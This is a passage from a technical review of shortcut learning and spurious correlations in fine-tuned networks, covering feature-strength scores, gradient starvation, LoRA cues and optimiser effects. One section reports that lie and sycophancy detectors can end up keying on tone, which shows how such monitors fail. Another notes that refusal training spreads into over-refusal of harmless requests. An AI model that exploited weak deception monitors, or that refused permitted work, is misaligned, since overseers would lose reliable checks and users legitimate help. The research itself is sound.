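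Each contest used two features, which give four combinations. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on two of these combinations, such as Spanish code with the label X and English prose with the label Y. They then tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. They ran each of the 663 feature pairs they could build both ways, so in another contest they fine-tuned the model to tell English code from Spanish prose.

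The result of a contest is the average of two log-odds:

D = ½ × (log-odds of X for Spanish prose + log-odds of Y for English code)

D is positive if the model follows language and negative if it follows code. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single score s, its feature strength, such that

D ≈ s_language − s_code

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. In an invented example, language beats code by 5 and code beats lying by 6. Scores of 9 for language, 4 for code and −2 for lying fit both results. They also predict that language will beat lying by 11, although nobody has tested that pair. On this scale, a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature.

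To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the rest and predicted the missing result. The scores predicted the right winner for 92.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They explained 74% of the variation in the margins, so they predict the winner better than the margin. Rankings from four other models, with up to 32 billion weights, correlated with the original ranking at 0.82 to 0.92.

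The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits), both of which affect the whole passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of lying against emotional tone, a passage calmly stated that tides come from clockwork engines that "Emperor Neptune VII" installed under the Atlantic. Although every sentence was false, the classifier classified the passage by its calm tone, with odds of about 270 to 1.

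This is a practical problem for anyone who trains a model to detect lies or sycophancy. If the lies in the training data also share a tone, the model will probably learn to detect the tone instead. Making the weaker feature more blatant moved the margin by 3.7 on average, which reversed 58% of near-ties but did not overturn the decisive contests, whose margins were between 10 and 30. In a model with 27 billion weights, the safety-related features were stronger, especially harmful advice, but most were still weak.

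### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model which feature to use. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompt, for example to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, the fine-tuned model relied more on the named feature than it did with a neutral prompt. This included most cases in which the model had favoured a different feature. In the 27-billion-weight model, the instruction worked quite well even when lying was the named feature. However, the model relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them.

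To use this method, the developer needs to know only the intended feature, not the competing cue. However, training can shift the model toward the intended feature without changing which of the two it mainly relies on, so the developer still has to test the model on examples where they predict different labels. Inoculation prompting, a related method, names an unwanted behaviour during training to keep it from spreading.

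The instruction had little effect on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a fixed model. Naming a feature in the instruction seems to change the model's answer but not much about how the model represents the passage.

### Where the scores fail

Which feature a model learns depends partly on how the features are paired, not only on their strength, though for most pairs the pairing made little difference. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Reversing the pairing also changed whether a model learned sycophancy or hedging. These changes tended to happen when the model represented the two features in similar ways, but the researchers could not find a rule that predicted them.

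Results were also unstable when the model had no strong preference between two features. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs, the model used neither feature and gave the same label to almost every passage. In others, retraining on the same data changed which feature the model used. The ranking of features held only partly when the researchers correlated six features instead of two, which matters because real datasets contain many cues at once.

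AI systems wrote and ran much of the code, and the lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry was the generated passages. A second language model had checked that each one belonged in its class, but the researcher had looked at only some of them. If the model that wrote the passages made the emotion vivid but the lies mild, models would consistently pick emotional tone for that reason, and the scores would still predict this well, so accurate predictions don't rule the problem out. The test with more blatant lies makes this a less likely explanation for the decisive results.

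### Why learning one example changes others

Training on Spanish code changes how the model labels Spanish prose, even though the training data contains no labeled Spanish prose. Ren's (2025) thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, explains this by splitting the effect of a single training step into three factors.

Suppose the model takes one gradient step of size η on a training example x_u with the label y_u. The effect on another example, x_o, depends on how sensitive the model's output for x_o is to the weights that the step changes. If the step is small, the change in the log-probabilities for x_o is

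Δ log p(x_o) ≈ −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y_u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction for the training example and the correct label, so an example the model already gets right with confidence has little effect. K measures how similarly the network's outputs for the two examples depend on its weights. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one.

Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. After a large training step on a picture of a 4, the network also gave a higher probability of "4" to a picture of a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions for a picture of a 0 hardly changed.

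A small invented model shows what this means for cues. Suppose a network represents each passage by two numbers, one for language and one for code, and training changes only the final layer. The similarity K is then the product of the language numbers plus the product of the code numbers:

| Passage | Language | Code | Similarity to Spanish code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
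| Spanish prose | 3 | −1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| English code | −3 | 1 | −9 + 1 = −8 |
| English prose | −3 | −1 | −9 − 1 = −10 |

A step that makes X more likely for Spanish code also makes it more likely for Spanish prose and less likely for English code. The model learns language because the language numbers are larger. If the numbers were ±L and ±C, the similarity of Spanish prose to Spanish code would be L² − C², with one term for each feature. Feature strength is also a difference between two such terms.

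The feature-strength researchers derived this result for linear probes, where it held well. In fine-tuned models, the correlation between a feature's strength and its effect on the model's activations was 0.63 when they averaged over the passage and 0.85 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Fine-tuning also changes the representations themselves, which the invented model does not account for.

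The full calculation is harder for a language model because it writes a sequence of tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) therefore applies the formula to the first token of the answer to study over-refusal. If the network processes a harmful request and a harmless one in similar ways, a training step that teaches it to refuse the harmful request will also make it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

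The similarities between examples can change during training, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. If so, the similarities a model learned in pretraining largely determine how training on one example changes its responses to others.

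### SFT compared with preference fine-tuning

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested whether the training method matters. They compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They built nine datasets with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and used them to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, 162 versions in all. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90% for five of the datasets:

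| Task and pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: results all between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: come from later in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
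| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are often more robust in maths and that SFT does better on questions about documents. The accuracies in the table fit this conclusion, but they are weak evidence about spurious correlations. The gaps between methods were already there when 10% of examples were affected, and in some rows the larger share made almost no difference to any method. SFT also made three passes through the data, at about seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO and KTO made one.

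The test was also limited because it measured accuracy on ordinary questions and included none where the cue conflicted with the right answer. It therefore could not distinguish a model that had learned to put dates in its answers without losing accuracy from one that had learned nothing from the dates.

The changes from 10% to 90% are more informative than the levels. When nearly all the preferred answers were "no answer", SFT lost about 36 percentage points and DPO lost 2.5. SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers it sees, which probably explains why it copied this one more completely, although the longer training may account for part of the difference.

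Other experiments suggest that the fine-tuning method affects how strongly a model adopts a cue more than it affects which cue the model adopts. In the feature-strength study, models adopted the same feature after SFT and DPO when the features clearly differed in strength. Jia and Wu's model followed misleading reward notes after both methods, but less often after DPO.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and single-token cues

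Many developers save computation by training only a small addition to the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each chosen weight matrix W and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 update has 8,192 and a rank-64 update has about 524,000.

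*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model fine-tuned in this way can come to rely on a single token in each prompt. The paper studied dates, country names and pieces of web markup that were associated with one label, as leftover page code can be in scraped data. In one test, a date made a model give the associated label to about 98% of 25,000 texts that contained it, regardless of their other content.

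The effect of rank depended on how prominent the cue was. With only one such token per text, a higher rank made the models rely on it more. Accuracy on texts without the token stayed about the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change. When the tokens made up a tenth of each affected text, a higher rank generally made the models more robust. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a larger update can capture meaningful features as well as the cue. Developers can't rely on either a low or a high rank to prevent shortcuts.

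A token that always appears with one label is an excellent predictor on the training data, so a model is likely to use it however it is trained. LoRA's low rank is therefore probably not the main cause of this reliance. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that models trained with full fine-tuning and with ordinary LoRA both changed many of their predictions when the spurious features were removed.

Low rank may still make minority examples harder to learn. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on examples whose annotators had disagreed about the label. This loss fell during full fine-tuning but rose under LoRA, apparently because the small update mainly fitted patterns on which annotators agreed. LoRA could raise the loss on minority examples in the same way, but the result only suggests this, because most minority examples have clear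 labels.

### How pretraining creates and prevents shortcuts

A pretrained model can represent many features before fine-tuning begins, but it does not necessarily use them all. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed this by comparing versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

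They then fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. In one task, every sentence with the positive label had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Test sentences had one feature without the other. In separate tests with only one feature at a time, most versions could recognise both kinds of feature.

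Even so, the versions with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly relied on the surface features. Only the public version often relied on grammar instead, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. Most versions made little use of sentence length but readily used capitalisation.

With more pretraining, models also needed fewer minority examples to adopt the grammatical rule. In one pairing, the public version needed only 10 among 10,000 training examples, while the versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The version trained on 1 million words did not adopt the rule even with 100. These were simple grammatical features, and Warstadt and colleagues note that models such as RoBERTa still took shortcuts on harder tasks such as natural language inference.

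How a model stores knowledge also seems to affect how well it generalises from fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) fine-tuned models on new relations, made by replacing the answers in familiar relations with arbitrary labels. The models generalised better when a simple linear probe could read the original answers from their activations before fine-tuning. The probe's success predicted generalisation better than the model's ability to recall the facts did. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also tended to match the probe's, so fine-tuning seems to build on the existing structure even where that structure is wrong.

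Pretraining can also supply the shortcut. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models to determine from patients' social histories whether they used drugs. The researchers counted false positives, cases in which a model reported past or current drug use that the notes did not document:

| Model | Notes that document alcohol use | Other notes |
|---|---|---|
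| Llama 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% |

The task was to extract what the note stated, so alcohol use was not evidence of drug use, although people who drink may be more likely to use drugs. Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether they misled the models. The error rate for notes that documented alcohol use fell from 66.2% to 55.2% for the larger model and from 32.4% to 26.9% for the fine-tuned one. The mentions therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained, perhaps because these notes also differed in other ways.

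Fine-tuning on clinical notes more than halved the false positives, so further training can weaken a shortcut as well as create one. But the models still relied on alcohol use. The gap in error rate between notes that documented alcohol use and notes that did not shrank from about 36 percentage points to 20, while the ratio between the two rates rose from 2 to 2.7. Sakib and colleagues think the association comes from pretraining, which is plausible because the models made the errors before any training on these notes. However, the researchers did not examine the pretraining data, and Llama's developers had already fine-tuned some versions to follow instructions, which could also have introduced the association.

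Instructions also helped here. Asking the larger model to reason step by step cut its false positive rate on notes that documented alcohol use from 66.2% to 33.8%, and warning it not to infer one behaviour from another cut the rate to 40.7%.

On notes that documented alcohol use, the fine-tuned model also had a higher false-positive rate for men (36.5%) than for women (22.0%). These percentages match 38 of 104 notes and 9 of 41, so chance could explain the difference in this model. The larger model had a gap in the same direction before any fine-tuning on the notes, which makes a real difference more likely.

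## Why dominant patterns are learned first

Gradient descent tends to learn dominant patterns first, and a pattern can be dominant in two ways. It can explain most of the data. In a set of translations, for example, the correspondence between the two languages accounts for nearly every word, while one translator's fondness for a certain synonym affects only a few. It can also be the simplest rule that predicts the label. In the filtered restaurant reviews, a model could separate positive from negative by looking for the word "ambiance", which is much easier than working out what the writer thought of the meal.

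If the task is the dominant pattern in the fine-tuning data, the model learns the task first and picks up accidental patterns later, so stopping training early may avoid most of them. If a spurious cue is dominant instead, the model learns that first and may then learn the intended feature slowly or not at all.

### Strong and weak patterns in a linear network

This order appears even in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns under gradient descent with squared error. They assumed that the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between inputs and outputs then splits into separate patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output.

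A pattern's strength s is the size of this correlation over the training set. It is larger if the pattern occurs in more examples or changes the output more. It describes the data, whereas the feature strength scores in the previous section describe which features a model tends to use.

To reproduce a pattern, the network needs a weight w₁ for it in the first layer and a weight w₂ in the second. Their product a = w₁w₂ is the network's response to the pattern, and learning is complete when a = s. The gradient for each weight passes through the other layer, so

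τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is one divided by the step size. If the two weights start out equal, their product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The response grows in proportion to its own size, so it rises very slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near s. Integrating from a starting value a₀ up to s/2 gives the time in which the network learns half of the pattern:

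t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 and one of strength 0.1 develop as follows:

| | Strength 1 | Strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach half of final size | 3.5τ | 23τ |
| Share of final size after 3.5τ | 50% | 2% |
| Share of final size after 6.9τ | 99.9% | 4% |

The weak pattern takes so long to learn because the network has two layers. In a one-layer network under the same assumptions, the response a to a pattern of strength s follows τ da/dt = s − a, and every pattern is half learned after about 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

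Suppose the translation task has strength 1 and the translator's preference for a particular synonym has strength 0.1. After training for 7τ, a network has learned nearly all of the task and almost none of the preference, but by 50τ it has learned both.

The exact solution also assumes that the patterns start out separate in the weights. When Saxe and colleagues instead simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, the solution was still a reasonable approximation. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same data, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

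The more serious limitation for spurious correlations is that these patterns are independent. Learning the translation task doesn't reduce the error that learning the synonym would remove, so the network learns the weak pattern late, but nothing stops it from doing so. A spurious cue and the intended feature, by contrast, predict the same label, so a network that has learned one may have little to gain from learning the other.

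### When the simplest rule is enough

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple rules before, or in place of, complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The simplest features need only one cut-off, while a feature along which positive and negative examples alternate in bands needs several.

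The MNIST-CIFAR test uses pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. In one class a 0 always appears above a car, and in the other a 1 always appears above a truck. Researchers trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 such pictures. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced either the digits or the photographs with random ones from the same set, which broke that half's link with the label.

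The networks still separated the classes perfectly when the photographs were random, and their confidence hardly changed, but they did no better than chance when the digits were random. Yet the photographs contained nearly all the information needed, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy telling the cars from the trucks without the digits.

The digit was still the slightly better predictor in that test, which may explain why the networks preferred it, but networks can also prefer a simple feature that predicts less well. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which one simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy and each of many complex features predicted it perfectly. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.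 With the simple feature present, changing the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. This is a more extreme case of what Hermann and colleagues had found, that networks give an easy feature too much weight, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points.

The outcome differs when the simple feature only partly determines the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph, for example a 1 with either a car or a cat, and labelled each pair by its photograph. The digit narrowed the choice to two labels, and the network needed the photograph to decide between them.

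The trained network used both the digit and the photograph, much like a decision tree that checks the digit first. When Du tested it on new combinations, it classified nearly every picture with a 1 as a car or a cat, and it labeled 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. It had evidently learned enough about the photographs to see that a dog looks more like a cat than a car, but the digit had already ruled out the correct label. This result describes how the network decides after training, and it may have learned the two features in a different order.

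All of these pictures are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers use such data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and in stacked pictures the features are at least obvious.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied real images in tasks where the useful information is in fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse components of the image, such as shading, even though the finer components predicted the label better. Removing the coarse components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on images from the same source and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. Some pretrained models had the same weakness,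 though large ones could avoid it.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network uses, and gradient starvation is one explanation of why it doesn't learn the others. Once a cue lets the network classify an example correctly and confidently, that example has little further effect on the weights.

The usual loss for two labels shows how quickly this happens. Let m be the margin, the network's score in favour of the correct label, which is negative if the network is wrong. The loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and the force with which the example pushes the margin up is

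1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, the margin m is about 0 and the force is 0.5. If a cue has raised m to 5, the force is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example may still contain the intended feature just as clearly, but the network has little error left to learn it from.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

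dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2. They proved that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and overlap in the examples. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. In Saxe and colleagues' network, by contrast, a strong pattern does not affect how far the network eventually learns a weak one.

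A small experiment shows the effect. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. This time the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. The curved boundary did not return when they trained for longer, changed the optimiser or tried several standard remedies for overfitting.

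Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful, because it prevents the network from overfitting to weaker features when the dominant one also holds in new data. This is the case when the task itself is the dominant pattern.

Minority examples avoid starvation because the cue makes the network misclassify them. At a margin of −5, the force is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. If the cue gives majority examples a margin of 5 and minority examples a margin of −5, minority examples supply about 94% of the remaining force when they make up 10% of the data, but only between 1% and 2% when they make up one example in 10,000. Whether a cue can block the intended feature therefore depends heavily on how common exceptions are in the data.

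### A proof for the XOR task

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces both the cue's early lead and the starvation of the intended feature through a complete training run. The paper studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model with the plain gradient from one random batch at a time.

Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the cue, which agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are random noise.

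| First number | Second number | Label | Third number in majority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, since each value appears equally often with each label. A network has to combine them, but it can use the third number directly.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and averages the results. All weights start small and random. For each neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar track c, the size of its weight on the cue, and v, the size of the part of its weights that points towards the XOR rule.

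A neuron can use the cue only if its weight on the cue has the same sign as its output weight. Some neurons start with mismatched signs, and training corrects them during a very short alignment period at the start.

Next comes the head start. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the changes in one step are

change in c ≈ η(c + θ)

change in v ≤ η(v + θ/√d)

where η is again the step size and θ is now the size of the starting weights. Both quantities can grow exponentially, like savings that earn interest on interest. But the extra term, which gets the growth going, is smaller for the XOR rule by a factor of √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. The reason is that the cue is correlated with the label from the first step, while a neuron gets a useful gradient for the XOR rule only to the extent that its random starting weights already point that way. At this stage the cue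 is far ahead but does not yet hold the XOR rule back.

Suppression begins once the cue determines nearly all of the network's predictions. Majority examples then have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ is the average of c² over the neurons. The changes become

change in c ≈ ηc(1 − λ − σ(γ))

change in v ≤ ηe^−γ × c²v + a small term

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and c² in the second line is the largest value of c² among the neurons. As γ rises, e^−γ shrinks and the XOR rule almost stops growing, which is gradient starvation. The cue's growth also slows, because less error remains. But the cue keeps growing as long as the remaining pull of the many majority examples outweighs that of the few minority examples, which requires λ to be smaller than about e^−γ.

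The theorem gives the result after a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger. For a large constant C, and with a probability of at least 1 − d^−C,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^−C

minority accuracy ≤ d^−C

As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples, where random guessing would get half right. Its average accuracy still approaches 100% because minority examples become rarer.

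Without the cue, the same kind of network can learn the XOR rule from about d times a power of log d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the cue prevents the network from learning the rule within that training time, even with the same amount of data. The theorem doesn't cover much longer training.

Earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) pointed in this direction. The simpler a cue was and the better it predicted the label, the more slowly networks learned the intended feature. The experiments also showed that networks don't always finish learning the cue before they begin on the intended feature. The theorem allows for this overlap, since the XOR rule can grow a little from the start.

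### How far the proof carries over to fine-tuning

The proof requires the minority share λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so λ must approach zero as the input length d grows. Only the suppression stage depends on this condition, and the head start exists at any fixed share below one half. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger fixed shares, the network could eventually learn the XOR rule as well.

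Some cues in fine-tuning data come close to the condition, such as "nobody is" in SNLI and the form of the invention questions in Tülu 3's data, which had no minority examples. Other cues, such as the broadest word-overlap rule in MultiNLI, are far from it. About 11% of the relevant pairs break that rule, which should give a model enough training signal to learn that overlap doesn't always predict the label.

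The choice of optimiser is a bigger departure. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. This should shrink the lead a cue gets from its larger gradient.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of optimizer affects which patterns a network learns. They proved for a two-layer network on artificial data that gradient descent learns a straight decision boundary, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent one that uses both informative inputs and makes fewer mistakes. In one experiment, a coloured patch in the corner of each picture indicated which group of digits it belonged to. When they swapped the colours in the test pictures, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6%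 correctly and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly.

They also repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment in a version where the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did:

| Worst-group accuracy on | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pictures | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Pictures with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Complete pictures, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

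Adam did better in every row, but its accuracy in the first two was still far below the 50% expected from guessing. The last row shows that both networks had learned a good deal about the photographs that they didn't use. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets, including MultiNLI and a set of toxic comments. It therefore seems to weaken the preference for simple cues without removing it. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the bias appeared with several optimisers. Switching to Adam also failed to restore the curved boundary in the starvation experiment.

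*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) disputes that one optimiser is always safer. Muon, a newer optimiser used for DeepSeek-V4 among others, goes further than Adam by rescaling each update to a weight matrix so that all of its independent directions have the same size. In the theory for a simplified version of Muon, the network's response to every pattern grows at the same speed. A weak pattern has less far to grow, so the network finishes learning it first, the reverse of the order in Saxe and colleagues' table. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) proves that this helps on data with rare classes, because the network no longer has to learn the common classes before the rare ones.

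Learning every pattern at once is less desirable when one of them is spurious. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for a long time and began to use the pixel only around when their test accuracy peaked. Networks trained with Muon used the pixel much earlier.

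They then varied the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was dim, SGD did better than Muon on digits without it, and when the pixel was bright, Muon did better. SGD concentrates on whichever pattern is dominant, which helps the network if that pattern is the digit and harms it if it is the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could outperform Adam in this test too, so Vasudeva and colleagues' results probably reflect datasets in which the cue was the dominant pattern.

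Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, while the XOR network has to build its features from random weights. If pretraining had already produced a unit that combines the first two numbers correctly, the intended feature would be as easy to use as the cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's approximation of early training, the pull on the cue is proportional to ½ − λ, and the pull on a feature of the same size that is always right would be proportional to ½. The factor of √d would be gone, and the network would learn the intended feature slightly faster than the cue.

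It is unclear how often real pretraining does this, though it surely varies by feature. The version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining often relied on a grammatical rule rather than a surface cue, which suggests that it had such units for grammar. But lying was among the weaker features even in a model with 27 billion weights, so the theorem describes training a lie detector better than training a grammar checker.

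### What fine-tuned language models learn first

There is less direct measurement than theory about the order in which language models learn patterns during fine-tuning, and the clearest measurements are of BERT and similar models. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with Adam for 20 passes through the data. They separately tracked the minority examples for the word-overlap cue, which were pairs where at least 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise but the hypothesis did not follow from it.

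Average accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising around the fifth pass. Accuracy on the minority pairs kept rising until about the tenth, and the training loss on such pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Longer training also raised overall accuracy on HANS, the test on which the overlap rules fail half the time, from the 53.8% scored by McCoy and colleagues' BERT to 62.5%. A BERT model with random starting weights scored only 49.9%, so pretraining mattered as well.

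Difficulty seems unlikely to be the main reason models take longer to learn the minority examples in MultiNLI, because models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy. However, the HANS sentences come from templates and may be easier than the minority pairs in MultiNLI. Difficulty clearly was part of the problem in another task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. Pairs such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" contain the same words, and models improved slowly on such pairs even when they trained on nothing else.

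The late improvement depended on the minority examples. As the researchers removed more of the high-overlap pairs without entailment, most pretrained models fell to nearly chance level on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. Gradient starvation would predict this result, because the minority pairs still produce a large error after the model has learned the overlap rule.

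Other, less direct observations agree with this order. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) reports that language models learn the most common shortcut features very early, when the loss falls fastest, and rarer features gradually afterwards. It therefore scores how much each training example depends on a shortcut by comparing the model after one pass through the training data with the fully trained model. A survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), cites a finding that reading-comprehension models learned a shortcut within the first few training steps, and that this affected what else they learned.

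A model can also fail to learn a pattern at all if the pattern is too rare. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) fine-tuned BERT to label names in news text and limited how many training sentences contained a certain type of name. BERT needed at least 25 examples before it began to recognise the type in new text, and it stopped improving at around 100. On a second dataset, the minimum was almost 50. BERT could still fit the training sentences with very few examples, so low training loss didn't mean that it had learned the pattern.

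One result doesn't fit the idea that models learn patterns strictly in order of strength. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022) examined BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on at most 1% of the usual examples. Before fine-tuning, the models strongly favoured some labels over others. Fine-tuning first changed their predictions for the minority labels, partly by teaching them to use words unrelated to the task. In Ren's formula, the effect of a training step is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the correct label. A pretrained model may therefore correct its largest errors first, while a network with small random weights has no such label preferences to correct.

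Findings also conflict on how long to train. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that on data with an XOR-like pattern, simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training, as the loss approaches zero. The proof relies on an assumption they checked only by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data, and their experiments with stacked digits and photographs supported this. In BERT, however, it was the later passes that improved accuracy on minority examples.

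The best amount of training depends on which pattern is dominant and whether the data contain exceptions to the cue. With the dim pixel, the digit was dominant, and SGD did best if it stopped before the network began to use the pixel. BERT learned the overlap cue first and needed more passes to learn from the exceptions. Developers usually stop when ordinary accuracy levels off, which for BERT is after three or four passes, before the model has learned most of what it can from the minority examples. To choose a stopping point, they need to track accuracy on those examples separately.

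## Why weaker regularities persist

Weaker patterns often persist in a model even when a dominant one determines most of its answers. A network may represent the intended feature internally but hardly use it. It may also learn the task and still keep a cue it learned earlier. A language model can retain a behavior from one stage of training through later stages with a different purpose. These outcomes have different causes, and researchers detect them in different ways.

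### Features that a network represents but hardly uses

The last layer of a classifier usually does something simple. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

score = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

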